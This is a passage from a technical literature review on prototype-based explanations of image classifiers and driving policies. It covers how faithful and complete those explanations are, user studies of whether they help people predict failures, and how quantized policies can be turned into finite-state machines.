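*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a prototype's score depends on pixels outside its box. For each test photograph of a bird, the researchers drew the box for the top-scoring prototype, then altered only the pixels outside it to lower the prototype's score as much as possible. If the box contained everything that affected the score, these changes could not lower it.

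In a standard ProtoPNet, changing only the pixels outside the explanation's box lowered the activation of the prototype shown by 23.7% on average. Between 13 and 14 prototypes of other species typically overtook it, and accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%.

Sacha and colleagues propose fixing this by changing how the network is trained. Each training image goes through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside the marked region blanked out, and the training penalises differences between the two maps of scores. They also cover random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, which pushes the network to rely on smaller areas. After this training, the same kind of tampering lowered ProtoPNet's scores by only 1.7% and its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy on untouched photographs stayed at 76.5%.

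The second pass lengthens training by about 40%. Random rectangles alone add almost no training time and achieved most of the improvement. With them, the scores fell by 5.0% and accuracy on untouched photographs rose to 78.6%. A developer with little time could reasonably use only the rectangles and skip the second pass.

The table shows results for four prototype networks, before the repair and with the repair's best variant. The shift of the box is the fraction of the combined area of the old and new boxes that lies in only one of them.

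| Network | Fall in score, before | Fall in score, after | Shift of the box, before | Shift of the box, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 20.7% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 31.8% | 30.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 16.0% | 9.0% |

ProtoPool gained little. Sacha and colleagues suggest this is because its scoring formula already favours focused responses, but its boxes moved more than any other model's both before and after, so the formula can't have made the responses very focused. TesNet was fairly robust from the start, and they attribute this to its similarity measure, which projects patches onto the prototype vectors instead of measuring distances. PW-Net, like ProtoPNet, measures distances.

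These figures describe a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most damaging changes. Ordinary variation in the background would probably do less harm. Still, a box implies that the rest of the picture did not matter, which is wrong for the unrepaired ProtoPNet.

Wolf and colleagues keep the way the network learns its prototypes and replace the heat map. Their method, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the distance between the image and the prototype. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among the players. A pixel's share is its average effect on the distance when it is added to each possible combination of the other pixels. The number of combinations doubles with every extra pixel, so ProtoPFaith approximates the shares.

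Shapley values satisfy a set of formal conditions, including that a pixel with no effect gets a share of zero and that the shares add up to the whole result. Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if it meets every condition, which is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's view of faithfulness as a matter of degree. The heat maps fail this standard, but the final step from distances to class totals meets it, provided that the network drops the logarithm from its similarity formula so that each total is a plain weighted sum of distances.

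To compare the two kinds of map, they took the training image behind each prototype, where the distance is zero by construction. They removed pixels in the order of importance that the map gave them and recorded how fast the distance grew. In their scoring, lower numbers are better:

| Images | ProtoPNet's own maps | ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | -0.0004 | -3.72 |
| Dogs | -0.0018 | -1.85 |
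| Chest X-rays | -0.0014 | -8.82 |

Removing the pixels that ProtoPNet's maps ranked highest barely changed the distance. On the chest X-rays, these maps placed nearly all the prototypes in the background, where a doctor could learn nothing about the diagnosis.

ProtoPFaith's maps are more accurate but harder to read. For birds, most of them covered the head and body along with large parts of the background. Wolf and colleagues concede this drawback and leave it to future work to find explanations that are both faithful and easy to understand. The small box may have been attractive partly because it left out most of what the network was using.

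Someone building a new network can train it with Sacha and colleagues' method until the boxes are nearly right. An auditor who receives a finished network can't retrain it, so they would do better with a map that fits the network as it is, even if the map shows an inconveniently large area.

### Too few prototypes to settle the decision

Even if the likeness is real and the box is correct, the explanation may leave out scores that could have changed the outcome. The weights show how this happened with Soria and colleagues' penguins, where the royal beak came first in the explanations for two opposite decisions.

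| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, first photograph | Score, second photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

In the first photograph, the emperor total is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47, and the royal total is 115. In the second, higher emperor scores raise the emperor total to 137, but the royal beak is still at the top of the list.

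Soria and colleagues' remedy is the abductive latent explanation, a set of facts about the latent vectors, such as the scores of certain prototypes. Every image for which these facts hold is guaranteed to get the same class. Their simplest method adds prototypes to the explanation from highest score to lowest, and after each addition checks whether any rival class could win in the worst case. The remaining prototypes rank below those in the explanation, so their scores can be anywhere from zero to the lowest score in it. For each rival, the check sets each of these unknown scores to whichever extreme helps that rival most.

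The first penguin photograph needs two rounds of this. If the explanation contains only the royal beak, with its score of 8, the other scores can be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case, both emperor features and the black back score 8 and the royal crests score 0. The emperor total is then 216 and the royal total is 120, so the decision is not safe.

The next prototype in the ranking is the emperor neck patch, with a score of 3. Once the explanation includes it, the remaining three can each score at most 3. In the worst case, the emperor total is now 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and the royal total is 15 + 80 = 95. So the photograph is "royal" whatever the remaining scores are, and the explanation is complete with two prototypes.

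The prototype that completes the explanation is a feature of the wrong species. It belongs there because its score is low, and no prototype ranked below it can score higher. Someone who picked prototypes because they supported the decision would have shown the royal crests and left out the evidence that the emperor features were weak.

#### Bounding the scores that nobody shows

A ceiling based on rank is crude. The positions of the prototypes contain more information, because they never change after training and anyone with the network can measure the distances between them. Suppose a patch $z$ lies at a known distance from prototype $p_j$. By the triangle inequality, its distance from any other prototype $p_i$ has to satisfy

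$$|d(z, p_j) - d(p_j, p_i)| \le d(z, p_i) \le d(z, p_j) + d(p_j, p_i)$$

For example, if a patch is at distance 1 from the royal beak, and the royal beak is at distance 5 from the emperor beak, then the patch is between 4 and 6 away from the emperor beak. ProtoPNet's formula, which uses squared distances, gives the patch a similarity of about 0.69 to the royal beak and between 0.03 and 0.06 to the emperor beak. Measuring the patch's distance to the royal beak therefore nearly rules out the emperor beak at this patch.

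A prototype's final score is its highest score over all patches, so the method needs bounds for every patch in the grid. It therefore builds explanations from pairs of one prototype and one position. It adds pairs until the decision is safe, then tries removing them one at a time and keeps only those needed for the decision to stay safe.

Soria and colleagues also tried a more elaborate version. Each known distance places the patch on the surface of a sphere around a prototype, and two such spheres meet in a smaller region, so each new distance should tighten the bounds. But this version produced larger explanations than the plain inequality on all three data sets where it finished, and it exceeded a two-day limit on some of the sets with larger images.

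#### How large the guaranteed explanations are

They trained one ProtoPNet for each of seven data sets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes the ranking method needed on five of those data sets.

| Images | Prototypes at the start | Needed when the output was right | Needed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | no errors in the sample |
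| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cats and dogs (Oxford Pet) | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

A person might read through nine prototypes, but not 217. Soria and colleagues accept that explanations this large are of little use to people, but they think the size reveals that the networks' decisions depend on far more comparisons than the usual display shows.

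They also say that nearly all ordinary ProtoPNet explanations, which list at most about ten prototypes, are misleading for these networks. The averages don't quite support that. Correct decisions about cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so many of them may have needed fewer than ten. The worst-case check also allows combinations of scores that perhaps no real photograph would produce, so a shorter explanation might be sufficient in practice even though the method can't certify it.

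The triangle inequality helped most when there were the fewest distances to bound. On CIFAR-10, where a single latent vector represents the whole image, correct decisions needed only 6.6 pairs on average, compared with 36.9 prototypes for the ranking method. On birds, with 49 positions per photograph, correct decisions needed 671 of 98,000 pairs. Wrong decisions about birds needed all 98,000, so the method did not narrow down what accounted for them.

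An auditor might treat an unusually long guaranteed explanation as a reason to recheck the decision. On cars, these explanations were on average more than ten times longer for wrong decisions than for right ones. How well this would work for individual images depends on how much the lengths for right and wrong decisions overlap, which the averages don't show.

### Three networks compared on 22 measures

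Each of these studies looked at one kind of fault. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and the newer PIPNet on 22 measures that touch on all three kinds of fault. Their four data sets contained birds, cars, ten kinds of animals photographed against varying backgrounds, and animals with several labels each.

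PIPNet learns from pairs of altered copies of the same image. Training rewards it for assigning matching patches in the two copies to the same prototype, and for assigning each patch to only one prototype. PIPNet allows only positive weights between prototypes and classes, so detecting a prototype can raise a class's score but never lower it.

One measure counts the active prototypes in each image, meaning those that score more than a tenth of the highest score. The count roughly indicates how much a short explanation leaves out.

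| Network | Birds: accuracy | Birds: active prototypes | Ten animals: accuracy | Ten animals: active prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 1,348 | 90.0% | 15.6 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 168 | 89.9% | 3.4 |
| PIPNet | 74.0% | 68 | 91.4% | 70.8 |

On an average bird photograph, two thirds of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes were active, which fits Soria and colleagues' finding that ten are rarely enough to account for a decision. PIPNet was more accurate on birds with far fewer active prototypes, and Schlinge and colleagues rate it more interpretable than ProtoPNet or ProtoPool. But the number of active prototypes in PIPNet hardly changed with the task. On the ten animals, it still used about 71, while ProtoPool used three or four.

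PIPNet's prototypes were also the most stable when the researchers slightly changed the brightness, colour, sharpness and compression of the images. PIPNet is trained for this stability, which suggests that the kind of failure Hoffmann and colleagues found depends partly on training. The heat maps also matched PIPNet's behaviour better than they matched the behaviour of the other two networks. Schlinge and colleagues drew the maps more carefully than ProtoPNet's stretching does, but the results were still mixed. They conclude that such maps work well only when the network has learned to keep different features apart.

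None of the three networks met every criterion. In all three, a single prototype tended to cover several parts of the bird. People could often guess what a prototype meant from one picture, but the guess no longer fit when they compared it with the picture from the training set. When Schlinge and colleagues removed the prototypes that ProtoPNet's pruning rule classifies as background, accuracy on birds fell by about one point, so at least some of those prototypes had contributed to the decisions.

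Their networks were 5 to 10% less accurate on birds and cars than the original papers reported, partly because they gave all three the same coarse grid and used shorter prototype vectors. Better training might improve the explanations as well as the accuracy.

### The same failures in a policy

The penguin classifier has two outputs, so it converts into a policy with two actions, where "emperor" means braking and "royal" means turning left. The scores of the braking prototypes can rise from 1 and 3 to 6 and 7 without either one becoming the highest, so the car brakes while the explanation still shows the left-hand bend.

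With continuous actions, the same omission leaves a range of possible actions. The simplified driver from the earlier worked example had similarities of 2.40 to the left-hand bend, 0.69 to the straight road and 0.22 to the right-hand bend, and it steered at -0.97, nearly full left. If the explanation gives only the left-hand bend and its score, the right-hand bend's score could be anything from 0 to 2.40, so the steering could be anything from -0.98 to 0 (straight ahead). The gas could also be anything from 0 to 2.40.

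Adding the second-ranked prototype, the straight road, nearly removes the uncertainty. It fixes the gas at 0.69 and limits the right-hand bend to at most 0.69, so the steering must lie between -0.98 and -0.94. For continuous actions, "the same decision" has to mean the same within a tolerance that the auditor must choose. A steering difference of 0.04 would hardly ever matter, but one of 0.98 could put the car off the road.

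PW-Net can avoid this failure more easily than a bird classifier. Its racing agent has only four kinds of prototype, so an explanation can list all the scores and weights, and readers can calculate the action from them. The failure returns when a designer shows only the best match to keep the display simple, or when the number of prototypes grows.

For longer lists, the ranking method would still work with PW-Net, but Soria and colleagues' tighter bounds would not transfer directly. The triangle inequality requires all the distances to belong to one space, and PW-Net projects the latent vector separately for each prototype, so the distance to the left-hand bend does not limit the distance to the right-hand bend. Shared-PW-Net meets the condition because it uses a single projection for all its prototypes. It also turns each state into one vector, which makes it more like the CIFAR-10 case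 than the birds, so it is a promising candidate for short explanations with a guarantee.

In principle, closeness in PW-Net's latent space can also differ from visible likeness, because any clue that predicts the agent's action can bring two frames together in its projections. A frame could be close to the left-hand bend prototype because the steering gauge in the image already shows left, while a person comparing the roads would take the bend for the reason. An auditor could check this by blanking out the gauge and recalculating the score, much as Nauta and colleagues checked hue and texture.

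Misplaced boxes are less of a problem for PW-Net, because it compares whole frames and its basic explanation marks no region. The reader therefore has to guess which part of the frame mattered. If a designer adds a heat map to help, the findings of Sacha, Wolf and their colleagues about such maps apply.

The same doubt about likeness applies to ProtoSAC wherever it measures similarity in a learned space. When the state is a list of measurements, the equivalent of a misplaced box would be a wrong belief about which measurements produced the match. ProtoSAC's explanations can also omit decisive prototypes. Because ProtoSAC samples its actions, an explanation is sufficient if every state that fits it gets nearly the same distribution over actions.

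None of the experiments on compression, altered backgrounds or guaranteed explanations included PW-Net or ProtoSAC. The arithmetic of omitted prototypes still applies to both agents, because it depends only on how they combine their scores. The other two failures depend on what an encoder has learned, so the rates measured on bird photographs cannot be used to estimate how often they would occur in a driving policy.

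## Do prototypes help people foresee what an agent will do?

Only experiments with people can show whether prototypes help them predict an agent, because an explanation's faithfulness and completeness might not determine how useful it is to them. Two teams have run such experiments with PW-Net, the wrapper that computes an agent's actions from how similar its current state is to example states. Most of the other evidence comes from image classifiers.

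### Two studies with agents

In a user study, Kenny and colleagues found that people had better-calibrated trust and performed better on the task with PW-Net than with standard explanation methods or an unexplained black box. Their abstract gives no figures for these results. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on an agent where it does well and doubt it where it fails. Calibration is better evidence of foresight than task performance, because people can also perform well by blindly following a good agent.

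Vamshi and Yang tested the prototypes that their automatic method had selected for the racing car. One group of 25 people saw example pictures for the car's actions. A second group of 25 saw no pictures and read that the car had learned from millions of simulations but that "no explanation is available". Both groups then looked at 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. The car drove safely in all ten scenes from the standard game and failed in all ten from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles.

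The two groups gave the familiar scenes similar ratings. On the failures, the group without pictures tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the prototype group's ratings were more accurate. Vamshi and Yang conclude that prototypes help people anticipate failures. They present the result in plots and words, without a significance test, confidence interval or effect size, so readers can't tell whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

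The agreement on familiar scenes counts in the prototypes' favour, because if the pictures had just made people more pessimistic, the prototype group would have rated the safe scenes lower too. But those scenes were unlikely to show a benefit, since people who already expect a good driver to manage an ordinary bend have little to learn from an explanation.

Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action. They slightly preferred the human-picked prototypes for every action except acceleration, where the ratings were about equal. These ratings measure how convincing the pictures are. Nobody used the human-picked prototypes in the prediction task, so the study can't show whether they would have helped people foresee more failures.

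### Was it understanding, or just novelty?

In Vamshi and Yang's study, every unfamiliar scene ended in failure and every familiar one ended safely. A participant could have predicted all 20 outcomes correctly by expecting a crash whenever a scene looked strange, without knowing anything about how the car chooses its actions.

The prototypes make this rule easier to apply because they show ordinary driving in the game, and a road with red obstacles resembles none of them. Instead of these pictures, the other group read the sentence about millions of simulations, which may have suggested to them that the car had practised with obstacles. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from that text.

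Recognising an unfamiliar scene is useful, but a computer can do it by measuring the distance to the nearest prototype. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) trained ProtoPNet on 150 bird species, then tested this method on photographs of 50 other species and pictures of house numbers. A house number lay farther from its nearest prototype than a familiar bird did in 95.8% of random pairings. For the new bird species, the figure was only 69.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

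The distance therefore worked well for obvious novelty but poorly for subtle novelty. A racing car may well fail on subtle novelty, such as a bend slightly tighter than any in training. It may also have no trouble driving past scenery it has never seen, so an auditor who treats every strange scene as dangerous will raise false alarms. Novelty also doesn't help predict failures in ordinary-looking scenes.

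### People accept explanations of wrong answers

*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a position paper on explaining models of tabular data, gives a reason to expect prototypes to suit people. It argues that people naturally reason by similarity, and that without a real example they imagine one, often from biased assumptions. But an explanation can be easy to understand and still fail to reveal an error.

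*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people could judge bird classifiers' answers using four kinds of explanation. Two use prototypes: ProtoPNet, and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the correct one. Each method had 50 participants per task. The researchers hid the species names and chose birds, which few participants would know well, so that people would have to rely on the explanations.

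| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct answer picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

The last column covers images that the network classified correctly, and random guessing would score 25%. Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what you have already been told. ProtoPNet's explanations did carry some information, since people accepted correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the difference was only about 3 points.

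People accepted fewer wrong predictions with ProtoPNet than with any other method, so prototypes were not worse than heat maps in general. People accepted the most wrong predictions with GradCAM, but it produced the best results when they could compare four explanations. This suggests that how designers display an explanation matters as much as its type. ProtoPNet's usual display shows ten prototypes of the predicted species and none of rival species, so everything in it supports the prediction. A driving display that shows only the left-hand bend when the car turns left has the same weakness. Showing the evidence for braking next to it would let people compare the two.

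Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06), and for ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship. This extends Hoffmann and colleagues' finding about latent distance and visible likeness, because here the mismatch appeared in untampered images.

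People still liked the explanations. For a high-risk use such as autonomous driving, they said a model without explanations would have to be 10.9% more accurate on average before they would choose it over one with explanations. They also overestimated their understanding, which they rated 3.8 on average before seeing how they had done on the task and 3.5 afterward (3 meant fair and 4 meant good).

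Later work also suggests that self-reported understanding is a poor substitute for a prediction that somebody can check. The user study in *EPIC* (2025), a method that adds prototype explanations to already trained image classifiers, found that people were confident in correct predictions but had trouble spotting wrong ones. In pilot tests for *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed about the robot.

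These acceptance rates don't carry over directly to a racing car. Most people can't tell whether a bird classifier has identified the right species, but they know a car shouldn't hit an obstacle. That knowledge could protect them from a misleading explanation, but it could also lead them to assume that the car sees the danger as they do.

### The reply to HIVE

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that HIVE's design was flawed. It covered only two prototype networks and one data set, and it relied on fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently. Its rectangles could cover more of the picture than the prototype had responded to. It also sorted the prototypes by class and hid their scores, although the networks compare all the prototypes and use the scores to decide.

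The objection to ratings doesn't apply to HIVE's four-way task, because people chose an answer there. The objection to hidden scores is more serious, because someone who never sees the scores can't follow the calculation.

Davoodi and colleagues ran their own experiments with six prototype networks and three data sets: birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They outlined the actual area of high activation instead of drawing a rectangle, and they replaced most ratings with choices between pairs. Participants judged whether the prototypes showed a recognisable, relevant part of the subject and whether each prototype matched the region it had responded to. In the last experiment, they guessed the network's decision from its ten highest-scoring prototypes. Results for four of the networks were:

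| Network | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Decisions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

Participants could reach the 96% without understanding the pictures, so it does not clearly rebut HIVE. Each prototype came with a relative score and the number of its class. The instructions told participants to look at these numbers and explained that the network's decision depends on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. If eight of the ten prototypes were labeled 17, 17 was a good guess. Counting labels worked badly for ProtoPool, whose prototypes each belong to several classes, and participants correctly guessed fewer than half of its decisions.

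Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. This made the test fair to the participants but excluded cases where a short explanation is insufficient. For ProtoPool on birds, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of decisions.

The two sets of results are compatible because people can follow the final sum when they have its terms, but learn much less from the pictures alone. Even in Davoodi and colleagues' experiments, people saw a likeness in fewer than half of each network's matches. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found a similar split in a study of 15 people. Given ProtoPNet's prototypes for one of ten everyday classes, participants named the class 98% of the time (55% for ProtoTree), yet they found only 27% of the individual prototypes totally useful for identifying it.

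Someone who has PW-Net's scores and weights for a frame can calculate the steering, but the scores exist only after the policy has processed that frame. To foresee a crash, people have to predict what the car will do before those scores exist. Vamshi and Yang's task is closer to this than Davoodi and colleagues' task, because its participants had only general examples of the car's actions.

### A study that would separate the two

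The PW-Net team used a stronger comparison to test CW-Net, their later design, which uses named concepts. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one study of 99 people compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The concept explanations improved people's predictions, including during surprising events. This is encouraging for explanations of driving agents, but it may not carry over to prototypes, because people shown a picture of a similar scene have to work out what the system detected without a phrase such as "approaching stopped vehicle".

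A study of prototypes would first have to separate failure from novelty. The simplest way is to use equal numbers of four kinds of scene:

| | Car drives safely | Car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scene looks familiar | Ordinary bends | Ordinary-looking bends that trigger a planted fault |
| Scene looks unfamiliar | New scenery that the car handles well | Red obstacles that the car hits |

With five scenes of each kind, the rule "if it looks strange, expect a crash" would be right for 10 of the 20 scenes, no better than guessing.

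In the racing game, it would be better to plant the fault by changing what the car learns to do in scenes it knows well. *ASQ-IT* (2023) used faults of this kind in a simulated highway, where one agent favoured the top lane and another tried to collide with other cars. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately weakens a model by training it on too little data from certain regions, then scores people on whether they can find those regions. Doing this in the racing game would bring the problem back, because scenes missing from the training data would be novel to the car.

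The researchers could then train a sound driver and a faulty one, and show both sets of participants the same scenes. With identical scenes, participants could not tell which car would crash from how unusual a scene looked or from common sense about driving. If their predictions differed in the right direction between the two drivers, the explanations must have conveyed something about the policies.

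Four groups would be needed for each driver, all with the same written introduction:

- one with no pictures
- one with random frames from training
- one with the real prototypes, labelled with their actions
- one with the same prototypes but the action labels shuffled

The random frames matter most because they show what is familiar without revealing how the car chooses. If they help as much as the prototypes do, the benefit comes from recognising novelty. The shuffled labels act as a placebo. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who received empty explanations had an average test error of 3.05, compared with 2.87 for those who received no explanation and 2.52 for those who received explanations they could act on.

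Participants would first study scenes with explanations, then make predictions on new scenes without explanations. *RACCER* (2023), a study of explanations for game-playing agents, used this order, with ten example states for each agent. Participants should predict the action as well as the outcome, because "it will brake too late" is harder to guess than "it will crash". They should also say what would cause each failure, as in the 70-person trial in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025).

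A further test could change one detail of a scene and ask people to predict again. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) did this with language models and found that some explanations distracted people because they were persuasive but not diagnostic. For the racing car, the researchers could alter the steering gauge and leave the road unchanged. Someone who believed that the car responds only to the road would predict the same action as before, and the researchers could check that prediction by running the policy on the altered scene.

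If people foresee familiar-looking failures better with the real prototypes than with the random frames, they have learned something about the policy. If the prototypes help only with the red obstacles and also make people distrust harmless new scenery, people are detecting novelty.

Each group would need more than 25 people. At the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two groups of 25 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the same reliability takes about 63 people per group. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Kim and colleagues ran one of their 50-person studies for $70. They found that the time and expertise needed to design a study were harder to obtain.

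## How is a policy quantized, and can the result be read as a finite-state machine?

If a codebook agent quantizes both its observations and its memory, its whole behaviour fits into a table with a row for each memory state and a column for each observation symbol. An auditor could read the table or check it with existing methods for finite-state machines. How much the auditor can trust the table depends on how training produced the codes and how many of the cells have been filled in.

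### Choosing a code

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built vector quantization into an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Their codebook holds $K$ vectors, $e_1$ to $e_K$, and the network replaces each latent vector $z$ with the nearest of them:

$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert, \qquad z_q = e_k$$

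Suppose the racing car's encoder produces two numbers per frame, the codebook has three codes, and the current frame gives $z = (1.4, 0.6)$.

| Code | Position | Squared distance from (1.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1.96 + 0.36 = 2.32 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92 |

Code 2 is nearest, so the later layers receive (2, 0). Another frame at (2.5, -0.3) also gets code 2, so the later layers can't distinguish the two frames unless they receive information about the image by another route.

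A choice among 512 codes carries 9 bits of information. Van den Oord and colleagues compressed whole frames from a three-dimensional game into three such codes, or 27 bits. The reconstructed frames still showed the layout of the room and the nearby walls, but the network had generated the textures rather than recovering them from the codes. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct images, so training does little to make it encode a small object that hardly affects the image, even if that object should determine the next action.

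### Training the codes

Picking the nearest code has no useful gradient. A small change in the latent vector usually leaves the code as it was, and at the border between two codes the output jumps. Van den Oord and colleagues get round this with a straight-through estimate. They calculate how the error would change if the selected code's numbers changed, then give that gradient to the encoder unaltered, as if the encoder's own output had gone on to the later layers. The full training error has three terms:

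$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lVert \text{sg}[z] - e_k \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z - \text{sg}[e_k] \rVert^2$$

The operator sg (stop gradient) marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. The first term measures the network's error on its task, which was reconstruction in the original work and could be choosing actions in a policy. The second term, the codebook loss, moves the selected code towards the encoder's output. Codes need this term because the straight-through estimate bypasses them, so they receive no gradient from the first term.

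The third term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the code. Without it, the outputs could keep growing while the codes lagged behind. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) adds that keeping the outputs close to their codes keeps the straight-through estimate accurate. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made no difference to their results.

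One training step on the example shows the effect of all three terms. To keep the arithmetic short, we use a step size of 0.1 and update the encoder's output directly, although real training changes the encoder's weights. Suppose the task gradient at code 2 is (6, 0), so the error would fall if the first number were a little smaller.

- The codebook loss moves code 2 from (2, 0) to (1.88, 0.12).
- The commitment loss moves the encoder's output by (0.03, -0.03).
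- The straight-through gradient moves the encoder's output by (-0.6, 0).

The output ends up at (0.83, 0.57). Its squared distance is now 1.01 from code 1 and 1.31 from code 2, so the same frame changes to code 1. The later layers now receive (0, 0) instead of (2, 0), a jump that can happen because the estimated gradient only indicated that a slightly smaller first number would help.

### Codes that nothing uses

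Code 3 did not move in that step, because the codebook loss updates only the selected code. If the encoder never produces a vector near code 3, the code may stay unused for the rest of training. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) describes this codebook collapse as a longstanding problem that can worsen in large codebooks.

*Beyond Stationarity* (2026) lists several remedies. SoundStream replaces rarely used codes with random vectors from the current training batch. SimVQ applies one shared linear transformation to all the codes, so a gradient for the selected code also moves the others. *NSVQ* (2026) counts how often the encoder selects each code during a pass through the data, then overwrites rarely selected codes with copies of often selected ones, optionally adding a little noise. It stops overwriting codes once it freezes the encoder.

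An auditor checking whether a codebook has collapsed needs to know both what share of its codes the encoder uses and how evenly it uses them. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) compares two codebooks that both score 100% for coverage, because the encoder uses every code at least sometimes. For evenness, the first scores 10.00, while the second scores only 1.02 because nearly all its data goes to a single code. A racing agent with the second codebook would log the same code on almost every frame.

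Even a well-used code is only a number until someone describes the cases assigned to it. *TopoEvo* (Wang, Liao and Wu, 2026) automates this step for a system that traces failures in cloud software. For each code, the system gathers the training cases that share it and records which measurements were typically abnormal, which log messages recurred, and whether trouble tended to arrive from other services or spread to them. Language-model agents then cite these descriptions as evidence. The codes represent the state of the software under diagnosis rather than the agents' reasoning, so they make the evidence easier to check but don't make the agents' policy more readable.

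### From a recurrent policy to a table

Quantizing single frames is not enough for a policy with memory. A recurrent network carries a memory vector from each step to the next, and that vector is as hard to read as any other latent vector. Koul, Greydanus and Fern dealt with both in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, by a procedure they call quantized bottleneck insertion:

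1. Train an ordinary recurrent policy. Their Atari agents reduce each screen to a list of features, combine these with a memory of 32 numbers, and choose an action from the updated memory.
2. Run the policy and record its features and memory vectors. For Atari, the researchers let each run go on normally for a random number of steps and then made 30% of the actions random, which gave them more varied data.
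3. Train two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the memory vectors. The middle layer of each consists of units that can take only the values -1, 0 and +1.
4. Insert the autoencoders into the policy, one where the features enter the memory and the other where the memory feeds back into itself. If they reconstructed their inputs perfectly, the policy would behave exactly as before.
5. If the score drops, fine-tune the network on the recorded runs until it matches the original policy's action probabilities. This was more stable than training it to copy only the chosen action.
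6. Run the quantized policy and list every distinct memory code and observation code that occurs. For each observed pair, enter the next memory code in a table. The result is a Moore machine, since each memory state has one action.
7. Minimize the machine by merging states that lead to the same behaviour, and merge observation symbols that have the same effect.

This method has no learned codebook. Each unit rounds its own number to one of three values, so the list of possible codes is implicit and enormous. A memory layer of 64 units allows $3^{64}$ combinations, or about $3 \times 10^{30}$, but the quantized Pong agent visited fewer than 400 of them. Rounding to zero is hard to learn with the usual tanh function, which is steepest at zero, so the researchers used a combination that is flat there:

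$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

Because the three-valued units are inside the network, the quantized policy can play the game itself. Older methods extracted a separate automaton to stand in for the network, so they are open to Rudin's objection that an explanation model can differ from the policy it explains. Inserting the units into the network avoids this problem as long as the quantized network is the one deployed. The table is further removed from the policy because it covers only the runs used to build it.

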